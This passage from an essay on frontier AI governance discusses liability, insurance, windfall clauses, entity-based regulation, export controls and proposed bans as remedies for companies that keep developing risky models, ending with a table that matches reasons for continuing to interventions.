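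Courts are well suited to harms with a clear victim and a solvent defendant, but much less suited to a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a company would pause only if it expected to bear more than $16 billion of the $40 billion harm. If it had $20 billion that a court could take and thought victims would win 60% of the time, it would expect to bear only $12 billion and would release the model at once. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would charge more for a riskier model before anything went wrong.

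Tan argues that liability can deter developers from risking even a disaster so large that no one could collect damages afterwards. A developer that deploys a flawed system cannot know beforehand whether the flaw will cause a limited disaster, for which it would have to pay, or a total one, so the penalty for a limited disaster also gives it a reason to avoid a total one. This is plausible, but liability would do less to deter a company that thinks limited disasters are unlikely.

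Sharing the prize makes it less painful to come second. Tan mentions windfall clauses, in which a developer commits in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profit. The best time to sign one is early, before any company knows whether it will win, because a likely winner has less reason to sign. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed instead of a single winner, and a shared prize would create that condition. But companies would have less reason to invest in good research if they had to share too much of the reward, and nobody has tested such a clause on a prize of this size.

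### Objections to binding rules

Critics of the companies' proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering". The suspicion grew in October 2026 after someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is happening openly and the public is wary of the industry.

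A sponsor's motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good, but the charge is a reason to be suspicious of rules that cost a small newcomer more than they cost the sponsor. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore spare newcomers, at least until they grow large.

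Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue that rules should apply to large developers, because rules based on a model's characteristics soon go out of date. A model's abilities now depend partly on the software around it and on the computing power it uses when it runs. Regulating the company also helps curb a race, because the rule covers each new project and the company cannot escape it by changing a system's technical form.

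No such rule covers every developer. Small companies may reach dangerous capabilities more cheaply in future, and foreign companies may ignore American law. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese side condemned it as a way to preserve American dominance. Amodei proposes combining a slower pace at home with tighter export controls on chips, so that other countries cannot use the time to overtake the United States.

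The New Indian Express contrasts this answer with a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. That outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off the laggard's chips does not eliminate it. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous failures with China may do more to encourage restraint than export controls would. Export controls could still lengthen the lead that makes a domestic pause feasible.

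Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would be simpler to state than a set of thresholds, but it would face the same problems with verification and foreign developers. It would also have to define when a system is too powerful, and Business Standard notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has managed to do so.

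Binding rules are a poor remedy when a company is continuing for reasons other than competition. A law takes years to pass and is a costly way to correct one manager's attachment to one model. A company's response to a proposed law can still help show why it continues. One that continues only because its rivals do should welcome a well-designed rule that stops them all. If it supports the rule in public while lobbying for exemptions, it probably has another reason to continue.

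### When the reason is unknown

| Reason for continuing | Suitable intervention | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost bias | Stopping criteria that an outsider holds, and a different person to decide | Managers avoid reporting the result that would trigger them |
| Cost of stopping | Suspension terms agreed before the spending | The company resumes too soon or never cancels |
| Uncertainty | New tests, shared results and a fixed wait | The wait ends without an answer |
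| Managers' private stakes | Prompt disclosure, independent evaluators and pay that does not punish stopping | Managers run weaker tests, or evaluators become dependent on the company |
| Competition | Rules that bind all rivals, with inspection and liability | Some developers stay outside the rules |

Outsiders often cannot tell which row applies. If the possible harm is large and irreversible, they should not wait to find out, because an agency with power to block a model can act whatever the company's motive. For less serious warnings, it makes sense to begin with inexpensive measures that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as stopping criteria, suspension terms and an estimate by someone with no stake in the project.

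A board that does not know why the company is continuing should keep each remedy in place while it adds the next, even if the first seems to fail. The manager in the earlier example, who had an inflated forecast, contract penalties and a private stake, would stop only after at least two of the three were gone, so each remedy would seem useless by itself. If the company still carries on after the board has dealt with bias, penalties and private stakes, the most likely remaining explanations are competition from rivals or a profit that does not count the harm to others. Both of those need rules from outside the company.
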